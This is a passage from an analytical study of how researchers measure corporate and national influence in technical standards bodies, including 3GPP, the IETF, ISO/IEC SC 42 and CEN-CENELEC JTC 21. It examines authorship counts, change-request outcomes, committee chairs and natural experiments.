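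3GPP's working papers seem more open to non-members than Perkins and colleagues suggest when they call them generally closed. Baron and colleagues downloaded more than 300,000 contributions from a file server that they describe as open to anyone, and 3GPP was still posting lists of approved change requests on its website in November 2025.

### Matching names to employers

Researchers have to clean up the records to find all of a company's drafts. In May 2026 the Datatracker contained 282 variants of the name "Huawei", according to Perkins and colleagues. Affiliations listed in the IETF's *Internet-Draft and RFC statistics* include a full stop, a date in 1998 and "(deceased)", and about 16% of authors have no known affiliation. The 3GPP records needed as much work. Baron and colleagues found 1,544 firm names listed as authors on change requests and traced them to 287 parent firms. They also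 sorted the 28,084 different ways that working groups had recorded their decisions on contributions into six categories.

When companies merge, anyone counting authors by employer has to decide which date's ownership to use. *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment* (McQuistin, Karan and colleagues, 2021) studied who wrote the RFCs published from 2001 to 2020. One of its charts counts Futurewei as Huawei and Sun Microsystems as Oracle. Oracle bought Sun in 2010, so an engineer who wrote for Sun in 2005 counts as an Oracle author. This helps in following a group of engineers over time, but measuring who had influence in 2005 requires the owner in 2005. The same chart lists Alcatel and Nokia separately, although Nokia bought Alcatel-Lucent in 2016.

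Sorting employers into sectors is even cruder. McQuistin and colleagues counted an author as academic if the employer's name contained "University", "Institute" or "College", so the largest "academic" employers in their data include NIST, the US government's standards and measurement agency. They found consultants by searching for the word "Consultant", which misses anyone who writes under the name of their own small firm.

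People also change jobs while a draft is in progress. The median RFC published in 2020 took 1,170 days from first draft to publication, up from 469 in 2001. An author who moves from a university to Google halfway through appears under both employers, because the Datatracker records the affiliation that applied to each version. A researcher can credit the first employer, the last or both, and should say which. The choice affects a minority of authors. *Two decades of IETF affiliations* (Zhang, McQuistin and colleagues, 2025) covers 73,764 participants and 6,940 organisations between 2001 and 2023. The paper's slides report that an employer was known for only 40.8% of these people, and that 12.2% of that group had changed employer.

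Participants who changed employer became more active for a short time, and their drafts were more likely to become RFCs, though they took longer to do so. The move may not be the cause, since companies may prefer to hire people whose drafts are already doing well. If it is the cause, a company that wants influence could have a reason to hire experienced IETF authors.

Doty (2021), in *Analyzing IETF Data*, argues for studying such moves because people who change employer take ideas along, and an organisation may hire people in order to affect a standard. At an IETF hackathon, Doty and others inferred participants' employers from email domains, meeting attendance, GitHub profiles and the author details on drafts. They then charted each organisation's participants and messages on three mailing lists. The method was workable, but the exercise was too small to give a corporate share for the IETF.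 Doty had just left the University of California, Berkeley for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group. A count by sector would record that as a loss for academia and a gain for civil society, although the same person was doing the work.

None of these methods detects money that reaches an author indirectly. IAB (2022), an Internet Architecture Board workshop report, records a discussion of tracing such "indirect" affiliations through funding. Until someone does this, a professor whose laboratory depends on a company's grants will be counted only as an academic.

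### What the IETF counts found

McQuistin and colleagues counted each author once a year for each employer, so someone who wrote five RFCs in a year counted the same as someone who wrote one. Cisco employed about 12% of authors in 2020 and had been the largest employer throughout. Huawei had 7.1%, down from a peak of 9.7% in 2018, and Google had 3.8%. Academics made up 13.6% of authors, close to their 14% share of attendees that Baron and Kanevskaia found for 2014 to 2017. At the IETF, at least, universities seem to write roughly in proportion to their attendance.

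The researchers also concluded that authorship had become more concentrated, because ten employers supplied 25.6% of authors in 2001 and 35.4% in 2020. The ten appear to be the same companies in both years, chosen for their size over the whole period. They include Google, which had no authors in the data until 2006, and Huawei, whose rise began in 2005. The ten largest employers of 2001 therefore probably supplied more than 25.6% of authors that year, so concentration probably rose by less than the two percentages imply. Zhang and colleagues, using a longer series and more kinds of activity, found that concentration was very roughly stable.

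Email gives a second measure of activity, but it is becoming less complete because some working groups have moved their discussions to GitHub. When McQuistin and colleagues did their study, 17 of 122 active groups listed a GitHub repository, and the group working on QUIC, a protocol for faster web connections, had largely replaced its mailing list with one. Email counts would therefore understate the activity of a company whose engineers hold their discussions on GitHub.

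### Whole or shared credit

Many proposals have several authors. With whole counting, every firm named on a proposal gets one credit. With shared counting, the firms divide one credit equally. Suppose one firm writes 10 proposals alone, and another puts its name to 20 proposals that each have three other sponsors. With whole counting, the second firm leads 20 to 10. With shared counting, it gets 20 × ¼ = 5 credits, so the first firm leads 10 to 5.

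In 3GPP, the choice of counting method matters more for work items, the documents that propose new features, than for contributions. Contributions have an average of 1.4 authoring firms, while work items need at least four supporting members and have an average of 9.6. Work items are the best public record of agenda influence in 3GPP, because a feature can't get a specification without one. Ten companies account for 58% of the supporting names by whole counting.

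Shared counting gives a firm that wrote most of the text the same fraction as a supporter that only agreed to be listed. Neither counting method shows who had the idea. Whether alliances make a proposal more likely to succeed is a separate question.

### What happened to 152,854 change requests

Besides the contributions, Baron and colleagues collected 3GPP's register of 152,854 change requests, which runs from November 1994 to September 2012. The groups agreed to 52% of them, sent 28% back for revision and rejected 2%. The rest were mostly withdrawn, postponed or never discussed. A search for corporate defeats that looked only at rejections would therefore find very few.

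The register also understates how often proposals succeed, because each revision has its own row. If a company submits a request, revises it twice and then gets agreement, the register shows two revised requests and one agreed request, a success rate of one in three for a proposal that passed. Leaving out the 42,640 rows marked as revised raises the agreement rate from 52% to 73%. The same correction raises the approval rate for the wider set of contributions from 27% to 36%. 3GPP's current lists also give each revision its own line. Its public list for a project on AI in 5G radio networks has 25 lines, but five are revisions of other requests on the list.

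Corrections make up 58% of the change requests in the register, and another 18% align one release of the standard with a change to an earlier one. Only 20% add or alter a feature. A firm could therefore have many accepted changes without having affected what a phone network does, although doing such work carefully may earn it goodwill that helps later.

Baron and colleagues also found that contributions were far more concentrated than attendance. Nine firms submitted 60% of all contributions between 2005 and 2013, while 161 of the 492 firms that had sent someone to a meeting submitted none. A list of attendees would therefore have been a poor guide to who was writing. The researchers suggest comparing firms' acceptance rates to see whether large incumbents push their own technology into the standard, but they publish only totals.

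### Two active firms and one that objects

A firm's apparent influence depends heavily on the measure. In a hypothetical case, Firm A submits 100 changes to a draft, and the group accepts 20. Firm B submits 20, and the group accepts 12. Firm C submits none, but it objects to one of the draft's requirements at a meeting, and the group removes that requirement.

| Measure | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C |
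|---|---|---|---|
| Changes submitted | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Changes accepted | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| Share of all accepted changes | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% |
| Success rate | 20% | 60% | Undefined |
| Requirements removed by objecting | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A proposed more changes than B and had more accepted, but B's success rate was three times A's, so either could truthfully claim to lead. Both could easily improve their figures, A by filing more small corrections and B by submitting only changes that nobody would oppose. Those changes would probably have passed whoever proposed them, so B's influence would be small however high its success rate.

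The corrections described above can also change the comparison. If 40 of A's 100 submissions were new versions of earlier ones, A made 60 proposals and its success rate was 33%. If A's 20 accepted changes followed 3GPP's usual mix, about four of them added or altered a feature. If all 12 of B's accepted changes added or altered features, B would lead by 12 to 4.

Firm C scores nothing on any measure that uses submissions. In 3GPP, any member can object to a contribution, and its author then has to work with the objector on a new version. Suppose C objects to the requirement it disliked in one of A's proposals, A resubmits the proposal without it, and the group agrees. The register lists one revised request and one agreed request, both under A's name, so C's success has increased A's score. If A had refused to remove the requirement, the chair could have called a vote, in which a proposal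 needs 71% support. C and its allies could have blocked it with 30% of the votes.

To find C, a researcher would have to compare successive versions, notice that a requirement had been removed, and read the minutes to see who had spoken against it. 3GPP's meeting reports describe the discussions in detail, and the IETF's mailing lists often contain the objection itself. This method is slow, and it fails if C objected in private conversation or if A left the requirement out because it expected C to object. Perkins and colleagues list informal discussion among the things that standards data only partly capture.

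### Weighting changes by importance

Giving important changes more weight improves on simple counts. Xu's master's thesis at Utrecht University, *An NLP-Driven Analysis of Technical Contributions and Governance Influence in 5G* (2025), did this for Release 18, the version of the 3GPP standards whose functions were fixed in December 2023. Xu sorted change requests into four tiers of impact. To do this on a large scale, Xu labeled a set of examples with help from OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, then used them to train a smaller model, RoBERTa, to classify the requests. Huawei, Nokia and Ericsson led among companies, and China led among countries. In Finland, Sweden and South Korea, one or two firms accounted for most of the national contribution.

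The method can cover far more documents than a team of engineers could read, and it stops an editorial fix from counting as much as a new feature. But the smaller model learned largely from GPT-4o's judgments of importance. Engineers could test its labels by rating a sample without seeing them and measuring how often the two agree. Xu calls the result technical influence, but under the definitions used here it is activity weighted by importance, because a request in the top tier may contain a change that every company wanted.

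Ericsson's *3GPP Release 18 Leadership* (2025) covers the same release and ranks Ericsson first. It uses four measures: the number of approved contributions, the amount of text they added to the specifications, the proportion of contributions approved, and time spent in chair positions. Ericsson is an interested party, but it acknowledges that the number of approved contributions is a weaker guide in groups that work mainly from discussion papers, and that a long correction may matter less than a short one. The text measure also works poorly for studying firms like C, because getting a requirement deleted adds no text and so scores nothing.

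Ericsson's chart for the radio groups lists Ericsson, Huawei and Nokia first, the same three companies that Xu found. The evidence that these firms did a large share of the work is therefore fairly good, but their order in each ranking depends on who chose the weights and which working groups they included.

Patent analysts have found the same split between volume and quality. In an analysis reported by MLex (2026), Huawei led on scale and standards participation, while Qualcomm had higher average technical influence per patent family (a group of patents on one invention). Political concern has often focused on volume. ITIF (2021), a technology policy think tank, described worries about the growing number of technical contributions from Chinese companies and about Chinese representatives voting as a bloc. Authorship data can show whether these contributions are growing, but checking for bloc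 voting requires records of votes.

### Who edits the AI standards

SC 42 and JTC 21 have no public equivalent of the 3GPP register, and outsiders cannot see their comment files. A researcher with those files could calculate success rates for Germany or Japan, as the example does for firms A and B, but not for Microsoft or Siemens, because the comments are labelled by country. JTC 21 also handles objections clause by clause. In November 2025, ETUC reported that the group writing the risk management standard had dealt with the "reconsideration requests" on two clauses and was working through those on a third. A list of who made those requests would be the best available evidence of activity by firms like C.

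Outsiders know the names of some editors. In autumn 2024 JTC 21's chair published a progress table and called this a highly unusual step for a standards committee. Corporate Europe Observatory found seven ISO/IEC standards with a listed editor and reported that six of the editors represented corporations, including two from Microsoft and one from IBM.

The seven standards are a small share of the 92 that SC 42 had published or was developing by July 2026. A random draw of seven editors would include six or more from companies about 6% of the time if exactly half of all SC 42 editors came from companies, and about a third of the time if 70% did. The finding therefore suggests a corporate majority among editors but gives little indication of its size. The seven were also not a random sample, because they were the standards with an editor listed in a European committee's table.

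An editor of an AI standard is not an author in the IETF's sense, because the editor mostly enters changes the group has agreed. The management standard ISO/IEC 42001 shows the reach and limits of this role. A Microsoft employee edited it in SC 42 and was also JTC 21's editor for the same item. According to an expert who sat on both committees, large American technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as the quality management standard for the AI Act. After a dispute that delayed the work by more than a year, JTC 21 instead agreed to start its own project and go through the text line by line, keeping what fitted European law.

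An editor count would have scored this as a corporate success on both committees. The companies may still have gained from the delay, which some interviewees suspected suited them, and from any wording that survived the line-by-line review. Because both 42001 and the resulting European standard, EN 18286, are published, outsiders can now compare them passage by passage to see how much of the international text survived. The comparison would not show which member of SC 42 had written that text.

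First drafts are harder to trace. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standards work, told Corporate Europe Observatory that drafting often starts from an empty page and an open call for contributions. Companies that already have an internal policy submit it, and it sets the frame for what follows. Such a company may then propose few changes because it likes the text, so it would rank near the bottom in a count of amendments. Researchers can detect this at the IETF, where the first version of a draft carries its authors' names, but not in JTC 21.

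### Text that comes from ISO and IEC

In the same progress table, more than a third of the standards under development in JTC 21 had a high or very high degree of similarity to ISO/IEC texts. Corporate Europe Observatory takes this as a sign that companies shape the European standards by first drafting the international ones. But the proportion is not unusual for European standards. At the end of 2023, 35% of all CEN standards were direct adoptions of ISO standards, and 81% of CENELEC's came from IEC. The comparison is rough, because these are adopted standards rather than similar ones.

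Similarity still matters for anyone counting authors, because it means that part of the text was written elsewhere. If a JTC 21 standard takes a definition from SC 42, even a perfect record of JTC 21's amendments would not show who wrote it. For example, ISO and IEC expect their standards to use a shared definition of risk, which treats it as something an organisation weighs against its opportunities. The expert who sat on both committees said nobody in SC 42 had challenged this definition until JTC 21 had to apply it to people's rights. An amendment count would have shown no disagreement about it, although it was one of the most consequential choices in the text.

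The table also shows the drafts as they stood in 2024, before Commission officials reviewed and criticized them, so the similarity may have fallen since. Researchers could measure it again from the published texts.

Researchers could also look at how strict the texts are. McQuistin and colleagues counted words in RFCs such as "MUST" and "SHOULD", which tell implementers how binding an instruction is, and found that the number per page rose until about 2010 and then levelled off. ISO standards similarly use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. One of Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said that lobbying by technology companies often kept SC 42's standards at the level of recommendations. Comparing an SC 42 standard with its European counterpart would show where a "should" became a "shall", though not who had wanted the weaker word, and would be easier to verify than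 the source's account.

### The small drafting groups

In October 2025, the Technical Board of CEN and CENELEC requested that small groups of already active experts finish six delayed drafts before submitting them to the working groups "for information and final comments". Working groups normally do the drafting themselves.

JTC 21's chair worked with the convenors and project leaders on the plan meant to answer the experts' objections. ETUC's November 2025 newsletter reports the dispute but does not give details of the plan or name the six standards or the members of the groups. Drafts on risk management, cybersecurity and logging went out for public enquiry in May 2026. The timing fits the claim that the measures sped up the work, but some of those drafts were already well advanced. The Commission, for example, had received the cybersecurity text for a preview by November 2025.

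The case for small groups is that more than 200 people cannot write a document together quickly. Small groups may also have formalised what was already happening, if the national committee officer was right that at most five people really write the standards. The word "active" does not necessarily favour companies. Corporate Europe Observatory, which is critical of the process, reports that the few civil society and independent experts on JTC 21 are very active in its working groups. Still, being active takes time, and large companies can pay for more of it.

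The change gives each member more influence over the text. If a company has two employees in a group of eight, it supplies a quarter of the people writing the draft, compared with 1% of the members on a committee of 200. Experts outside the group can still comment, but they see a finished draft and have less time to argue. A researcher who later obtained the working group's comments could find hundreds from trade unions and small firms and conclude that they had been heavily involved, even though most of the decisions had been made before they commented.

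Lists of the small groups' members probably contain a few dozen names. With employers added, they would show more about who wrote the six drafts than the full membership list of JTC 21.

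## Counting who holds the chairs

Outsiders cannot see who sits in JTC 21's small drafting groups, but the names of many committee leaders are public. Campaigners and researchers have therefore counted chairs too, reasoning that whoever runs a meeting has more say than those who attend it. The size of that advantage depends on what the rules let a leader do.

### What a committee leader may do

A committee chair in the ISO and IEC system runs the plenary meetings and oversees the programme of work. The rules require chairs to set aside the views of their own country, so a chair cannot also be a national delegate to the same committee. CEN and CENELEC require the same impartiality and give the chair no vote. A national standards body provides the secretariat, which circulates drafts, organises ballots and follows up on deadlines. The secretariat must also be neutral. In ISO and IEC it nominates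 the chair, and the parent committee approves the nomination.

Convenors have more direct control over a text, because they judge consensus and decide how long a group spends on a clause. ISO expects them to preside neutrally, but they are also experts with employers. Heads of delegation, who speak for a national body at plenaries, have much less formal freedom. Corporate Europe Observatory points out that they would break the rules if they departed from the position their national committee had agreed. They can still choose how enthusiastically to present that position.

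Because a chair is expected to be neutral, a company whose engineer chairs a committee loses an advocate there unless it can afford to send someone else as well.

Chairs who ignore the duty can do a lot of damage. In the early 1970s an American company dominated the market for devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. One of its executives was vice-chair of the engineering society committee that interpreted the boiler safety code. He and the chair helped draft a question to the society about devices like a new rival's, and the chair wrote the reply, which implied that the rival's product was unsafe. The company's sales staff showed the reply to customers. In 1982 the US Supreme Court held the society liable under antitrust law. Baron and Kanevskaia cite the case as a warning about chairs' conduct. Attendance lists and amendment counts would not have revealed this conduct.

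3GPP has written more safeguards into its procedures. Each working group elects its officers every two years, and a candidate needs a letter of support from their employer. The chair and vice-chair may not come from the same region or group of companies unless nobody else is available. A chair who changes employers can stay only if the group agrees. At the IETF, senior volunteers called area directors choose the chairs, and no rule requires balance between companies.

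### Who gets appointed at 3GPP and the IETF

Large companies hold more than their share of chairs. In Baron and Kanevskaia's data for 2014 to 2017, the 20 most active companies supplied 52% of attendees at 3GPP and 82% of its chairs. At the IETF, companies of all sizes supplied 52% of attendees and 73% of chairs. But the chairs were much more experienced than the average attendee. 3GPP chairs had attended about twice as many meetings, and IETF chairs had written 12 RFCs on average, compared with two.

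The researchers modelled 110 appointments at 3GPP and 585 at the IETF to separate the effect of a person's record from that of their employer's influence. For each vacancy, the candidates were everyone who had attended the group's meetings (at 3GPP) or the general meetings (at the IETF) in the previous year. The researchers estimated how each characteristic changed a person's odds of getting the chair.

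The table gives the odds for someone at one of the five most active companies (Cisco, Ericsson, Huawei, Nokia and Qualcomm) relative to someone at a company outside the top 20. A value of 2 means twice the odds. The values come from adding the paper's coefficients for the top five and the top 20, because the top five companies are also in the top 20.

| What the model takes into account | 3GPP | IETF |
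|---|---|---|
| Type and rank of employer | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| Also the person's experience and technical record | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Also the employer's wider involvement in standards | 1.2 | 1.7 |

At 3GPP, most of the large companies' advantage disappears once the model accounts for experience and how heavily the employer participates. The IETF result is harder to interpret because the significant advantage the paper reports for the top five is relative to the other 15 large companies, whose staff had lower odds than people at smaller firms. Compared with smaller firms, the top five have little advantage except in the last row.

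The researchers also followed people who changed employer, because attendance and authorship records don't capture every kind of ability. If the same engineer becomes more likely to get a chair after joining a large company, ability is a less convincing explanation. But a company might hire people because they are about to become chairs, so the researchers looked separately at people whose employer changed through a merger, takeover or spin-off. At the IETF, ending up at a top-five company this way raised a person's chance of getting a new chair, though the effect was significant only at the 10% level. At 3GPP it made no significant difference.

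The paper's text also reports 10% significance for a third IETF test, which tracks people over their whole careers, but the t statistic in its table is 1.53 for the top five, too low for that level. The clearest IETF result, significant at 1%, comes from the analysis of all job changes, the one most exposed to the hiring problem.

Baron and Kanevskaia conclude that standards bodies work largely as communities of experts, where people become chairs because of their track record. They suggest that 3GPP's balance rules restrain the big companies, whereas the IETF treats everyone as an individual, which leaves employers free to push for their own people. This is plausible, but the evidence that employers don't matter at 3GPP is thin. With 110 appointments, the estimate for the other 15 large companies is compatible with odds of appointment anywhere from a quarter lower than at smaller firms to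 nearly three times higher.

Controlling for experience also removes part of the effect of company spending. Someone whose employer funds forty trips will look better qualified than an equally able person whose employer funds four. The researchers acknowledge this, but argue that the experience belongs to the engineer, who can take it to another job. That fairly answers the claim that companies can fill chairs at will, but not the claim that money helps. Their research centre received funding from Qualcomm and Intel, both among the 20 companies. The researchers also note that the study covers only how people get chairs, not how they behave in them.

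### Chairs and attendance by country

Winzen and Weyrauch, in *Leaders and participation in transnational internet governance*, argue that chairs also affect who attends. They coded 31,899 attendances with identifiable affiliations at 27 IETF meetings between 2008 and 2017. At an average meeting, Americans outnumbered participants from the next seven countries combined. In 2019, 60% of the 242 working group chairs came from American organisations, and the rest came from only 17 other countries.

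Their explanation is "information patronage". Chairs know how the organisation works and tell people in their networks how to take part effectively, so countries with chairs send more people, some of whom become chairs. In their model, countries with five or more chairs sent roughly 15 to 20 more people to each meeting three years later, after allowing for technology exports, democracy, distance and population.

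The pattern also fits the opposite explanation, that countries with many engineers at the IETF end up with many chairs. Attendance at the July 2008 meeting accounts for about 90% of the variation in attendance between countries at the next 26 meetings, and so little change makes it hard to tell which came first. When the model allows for lasting differences between countries, the link with chairs weakens and is no longer consistently positive. Winzen and Weyrauch say that their analysis does not support strong causal claims.

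They also assigned each organisation to the country where its parent company is headquartered. An engineer at Google's Japanese subsidiary therefore counts as American, which is reasonable for a study of corporate power but misleading for one of national networks. This choice matters even more in the argument about China.

### Chinese companies and committee chairs

Christopher Krebs, then head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, told the Senate that employees of Huawei and China Mobile held key positions in the bodies writing 5G standards and might be able to steer them. Pollock and Taylor support that concern with a count in *Understanding China's Engagement in Technical Standards Bodies*. In April 2021, people from Chinese technology companies chaired or vice-chaired 13 of 3GPP's 15 working groups. At the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecoms,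 China held 21 of 66 such posts (more than 30%), while the United States held 7.6%. Pollock and Taylor describe this as part of a bid for dominance.

The 3GPP figure is less striking than it sounds. If each group had three officers, 13 people could cover 13 groups while holding only 29% of the 45 posts. The rule against choosing a chair and vice-chair from the same region also spreads companies from every region across the groups. Vice-chairs do not normally judge consensus, and Pollock and Taylor give no equivalent count for American or European companies.

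The ITU figure does have a comparison, which shows a clear imbalance, but the cause is less clear. Pollock and Taylor say Western companies cut back on standards work after the 2008 financial crisis, and quote long-serving participants in ETSI, the European telecoms standards body, who saw Chinese candidates win posts because nobody else stood. China may have wanted those chairs for strategic reasons, but the count would be the same if other countries had stopped competing for them.

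A 2023 book chapter, *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization*, reports that Chinese individuals made up a smaller share of chairs than of attendees at 3GPP, the IETF and the Wi-Fi committee. In Baron and Kanevskaia's figures for 2014 to 2017, people based in China were 19% of attendees and 8% of chairs at 3GPP, and 9% of attendees and 4% of chairs at the IETF.

Huawei's staff, however, held more chairs than their attendance would predict, as did the staff of other large companies. The two findings are compatible because not all Huawei employees are in China. Huawei stood out mainly because it had more attendees than any other company in all three bodies. It had also hired far more people with standards experience than its rivals. Since experience is the best predictor of a future chair, Huawei is likely to gain more chairs, according to the chapter. That would be ordinary growth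 under Baron and Kanevskaia's model, but someone worried about Huawei could reasonably see it as a slow way of buying influence.

The choice of which posts to count also affects the result. The chapter reports that the number of ISO and IEC secretariats held by Chinese organisations rose by nearly 70% in a decade, while the number of leadership positions in those bodies' technical committees barely grew or even fell.

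### Who leads SC 42 and JTC 21

In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory reported that a vice-president of Huawei's research arm chaired SC 42. Wael Diab, the chair since 2017, still holds the post. ISO's page does not list his employer, so I could not confirm from it that he still worked for Huawei in late 2026. A count by country would assign the post to the United States, which put him forward, while a count by employer in early 2025 would have assigned it to a Chinese company.

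The table combines several sources. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) named SC 42's convenors in November 2024. For JTC 21, CEN-CENELEC (2026) described Sebastian Hallensleben as chair in August 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *Standards support a competitive Europe* (2025) identifies the secretariat. A 2024 slide by Fischer names most of the working group leaders, some of whom may have since been replaced. The European Commission's reply to the Ombudsman covers the posts held by EU-funded organisations.

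| Post | Holder | Country | Date of record |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC 42 chair | Wael Diab | United States | 2026 |
| SC 42 secretariat | ANSI | United States | 2026 |
| SC 42 WG 1, foundational standards | Paul Cotton | Canada | November 2024 |
| SC 42 WG 2, data | David Boyd | United States | November 2024 |
| SC 42 WG 3, trustworthiness | David Filip | Ireland | November 2024 |
| SC 42 WG 4, use cases | Fumihiro Maruyama | Japan | November 2024 |
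| SC 42 WG 5, computational methods | Ning Sun | China | November 2024 |
| JTC 21 chair | Sebastian Hallensleben | Germany | August 2026 |
| JTC 21 secretariat | Danish Standards | Denmark | July 2025 |
| JTC 21 WG 1, advisory group | Patrick Bezombes (also vice-chair), Francisco Medeiros | France, Belgium | 2024 |
| JTC 21 WG 2, operational aspects | Small Business Standards | EU-wide body | After September 2025 |
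| JTC 21 WG 3, engineering | James Davenport, Anders Kofod-Petersen | UK, Denmark | 2024 |
| JTC 21 WG 4, foundational and societal | Laurence Devillers | France | 2024 |
| JTC 21 WG 5, cybersecurity | Not named | Not given | 2024 |
| JTC 21 inclusiveness task group | ETUC, with ANEC as co-chair | EU-wide bodies | After September 2025 |

The committee lists and ISO's parent-level records give each person's country but not their employer. For example, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) names Laura Lindsay as the next chair of JTC 1, and the resolution appointing her for 2027 to 2029 (ISO, 2026) adds only that she comes through ANSI.

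Counting convenors by country makes SC 42 look diverse. In November 2024 it had ten convenors from nine countries, including those of its joint groups with other committees. Two months later, Corporate Europe Observatory reported that many of the convenors were corporate, including employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA and a consultant who had spent 17 years at Microsoft. Profiles on company websites go out of date, so a current list of employers would need a declaration from each convenor.

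JTC 21 is the best evidence against a simple story of corporate control. Small Business Standards convenes Working Group 2, which writes the risk and quality management standards and one on conformity assessment. ETUC has led the inclusiveness task group since January 2023, and ANEC now co-chairs it. The task group produces a newsletter and proposes ways to widen participation, but does not write standards.

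The Working Group 2 post is therefore the more important of the two, though it is hard to say how its holder has used it. The group agreed the quality management standard unanimously, so the convenor did not have to overrule a final objection. Small Business Standards also represents businesses, and some of its members may want lighter rules. It would be as crude to count the post as a defeat for industry as to count every company employee as an ally of Microsoft.

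Hallensleben's conduct is a little easier to see, because he talks to outsiders. He told Corporate Europe Observatory that the AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001, which large American companies wanted JTC 21 to adopt, "do not fit together very well", a view that would not appear in a list of chairs.

### Delegations and hosts

Corporate Europe Observatory also found that Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations to JTC 21, including Ireland's. Neither CEN nor CENELEC publishes the names of heads of delegation, so outsiders cannot check whether this was still the case in late 2026. If so, Microsoft would have three speakers at plenaries, but not three votes. Its work inside the national committees probably matters more than who heads the delegations.

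Companies have also hosted or sponsored the meetings. Microsoft held JTC 21's February 2024 plenary at its Dublin office together with the Irish standards body, and Amazon sponsored the Turin plenary that November. Corporate Europe Observatory calls the Dublin meeting a display of soft power and notes that it took place as the AI Act was about to pass. The timing may be a coincidence, since standards committees often arrange venues far ahead. In April 2020, for example, SC 42 had hosts for its plenaries up to April 2023. Sponsorship saves a small national body money and gives the host's staff a good reason to talk to every delegate. Comparing decisions at sponsored and unsponsored plenaries could help show whether sponsorship also affects decisions, but JTC 21 has held too few plenaries for the comparison to mean much.

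### Weighting the posts

A simple count treats the convenor of JTC 21's Working Group 2 as equal to the leader of a task group that writes no standards. In a hypothetical committee with four groups, company employees convene three and a consumer organisation convenes the fourth, so companies hold 75% of the posts. If the consumer organisation's convenor oversees five of the eight standards that will have legal force, and the company convenors oversee the other three, the companies' share weighted by standards is 37.5%.

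A group with no finished standards still matters if it is a study group, because study groups decide what a committee should work on next. SC 42 began with three study groups, and all three convenors went on to convene working groups. Weighting posts by finished standards would have given those three a value of zero when they offered the most influence over the agenda.

Chairs could also be weighted by the commercial stakes of their groups. Baron and Kanevskaia tested whether a person's employer mattered more to becoming a chair where those stakes were higher. At the IETF, working for a company helped more in groups whose mailing lists had a larger share of corporate email, though the result was significant only at the 10% level. Working for one of the largest companies did not help more in those groups. At 3GPP, they found no stronger effect in the radio groups, which attract most of the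 patent declarations.

For AI standards, a useful weight for each convenor post would be the number of times the convenor had to rule on a sustained objection, since convenors have the most discretion then. The minutes that would show this are closed. Until they are public, a researcher can publish the unweighted count beside one or two weighted versions, and should choose the weights before looking up who holds the posts.

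## Testing whether participation changes the outcome

Baron and Kanevskaia's study of committee chairs covers only their appointment. To find out whether a chair, or anyone else on a committee, changes the standard, researchers have to estimate what the committee would have written without that person. Some compare firms that take part more with firms that take part less, some compare the result with what each participant had asked for, and some reconstruct a single decision step by step.

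### Firms with more contacts

The companies that write mobile phone standards in 3GPP also belong to industry consortia, private clubs that discuss, test or promote a technology. Members can agree on a proposal there before taking it to 3GPP. Motorola belonged to 35 wireless industry bodies in 2002, including 3GPP. Aija Leiponen's *Clubs and Standards* (2005) tested whether such contacts are associated with success inside 3GPP.

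Her sample was 122 of the 247 member firms. She counted each firm's memberships in 2000, then measured three outcomes for 2001 and 2002: its position in the network of firms backing new work items, the chair and vice-chair posts it held, and the share of its change requests that 3GPP approved. She controlled for size, patents, industry, region and private alliances. Firms with more memberships did better on all three measures. For change requests, only memberships in bodies formally linked to 3GPP had a significant effect of their own.

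The link with change requests is statistically strong but fairly small. The coefficient is 0.10 per membership (standard error 0.03), but it applies to an underlying tendency, not to the success rate itself. Only about a third of the firms submitted any change requests, and the rest are recorded with a success rate of zero, so for the average firm one more membership goes with a success rate roughly 3 percentage points higher. Part of that difference arises because well-connected firms are more likely to submit requests at all, which reflects activity rather than influence. When Leiponen repeated the test using the number of approved requests instead of the success rate, memberships still mattered, but firm size, which had barely mattered before, became highly significant.

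She also warns that a cross-section like this cannot show what caused what, and that her sample probably leans towards large, successful, listed companies.

### Why capable firms distort the comparison

Capable firms may join more clubs and also get more of their requests approved, even if the clubs don't help them. Researchers call this selection. Suppose 50 firms have strong engineering teams and get 60% of their requests approved, and another 50 have weaker teams and get 20% approved. Joining a club doesn't change either rate. If 40 of the strong firms and 10 of the weak ones join, members average 52% and non-members 28%. Someone comparing members with non-members might credit the clubs with the whole gap of 24 percentage points.

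Controlling for patent counts and firm size removes some of this distortion, but both are rough measures of how good a company's engineers are at standards work. Measuring memberships a year before the results helps little, since a firm that was strong in 2000 was probably still strong in 2002. Some participants may also care more about meeting partners than about the text of the standard. Bar and Leiponen (2014), in *Committee Composition and Networking in Standard Setting*, propose that firms contribute to open standards partly to improve their position in a network of cooperating firms.

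Selection can also hide influence. If companies send more people to the committees whose drafts worry them most, the committees that write the strictest AI standards may have the largest corporate delegations. A simple correlation would then suggest that corporate presence makes standards stricter, even if the delegates had weakened the drafts.

Climate delegations have the same problem. A government that depends on oil exports is likely to bring oil executives to a COP and also to resist a phase-out of fossil fuels, so its delegation's make-up would match its position even if the executives had no influence. A better test could use campaigners' counts of lobbyists on each delegation to follow the same country over several conferences and check whether its written submissions changed when the number of lobbyists did. A change of government could alter both, so the researcher would have to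 exclude those years or find countries where the government stayed the same.

### What a natural experiment needs

A natural experiment is an event that changes who takes part for reasons unrelated to their ability or to what they want from the outcome. It must affect only some participants, and there must be records from before and after it. Researchers can then compare the change in outcomes for the affected firms with the change for the rest, which removes any fixed difference in skill.

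Leiponen (2008), in *Competing Through Cooperation*, followed 3GPP firms over time and used two such events, a merger of consortia and the entry of Asian firms. She concluded that taking part in consortia increases firms' contributions to new specifications, and that contacts made there help with change requests. This is better evidence than the 2005 snapshot, but the estimates for private alliances between firms are less settled. The 2005 study found no link between alliances and successful change requests, while a working paper version of the 2008 study, also titled *Competing through cooperation*, concluded that alliances may help.

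*Innovating Standards Through Informal Consortia* (Delcamp and Leiponen, 2012) describes how seven consortia merged in late 2002 to form the Open Mobile Alliance, with nearly 200 founding companies. Some firms gained contacts through the merger and others lost them, while firms that had belonged to none of the seven served as a comparison group. Delcamp and Leiponen argue that, with so many founders, no single firm is likely to have had much say in the merger.

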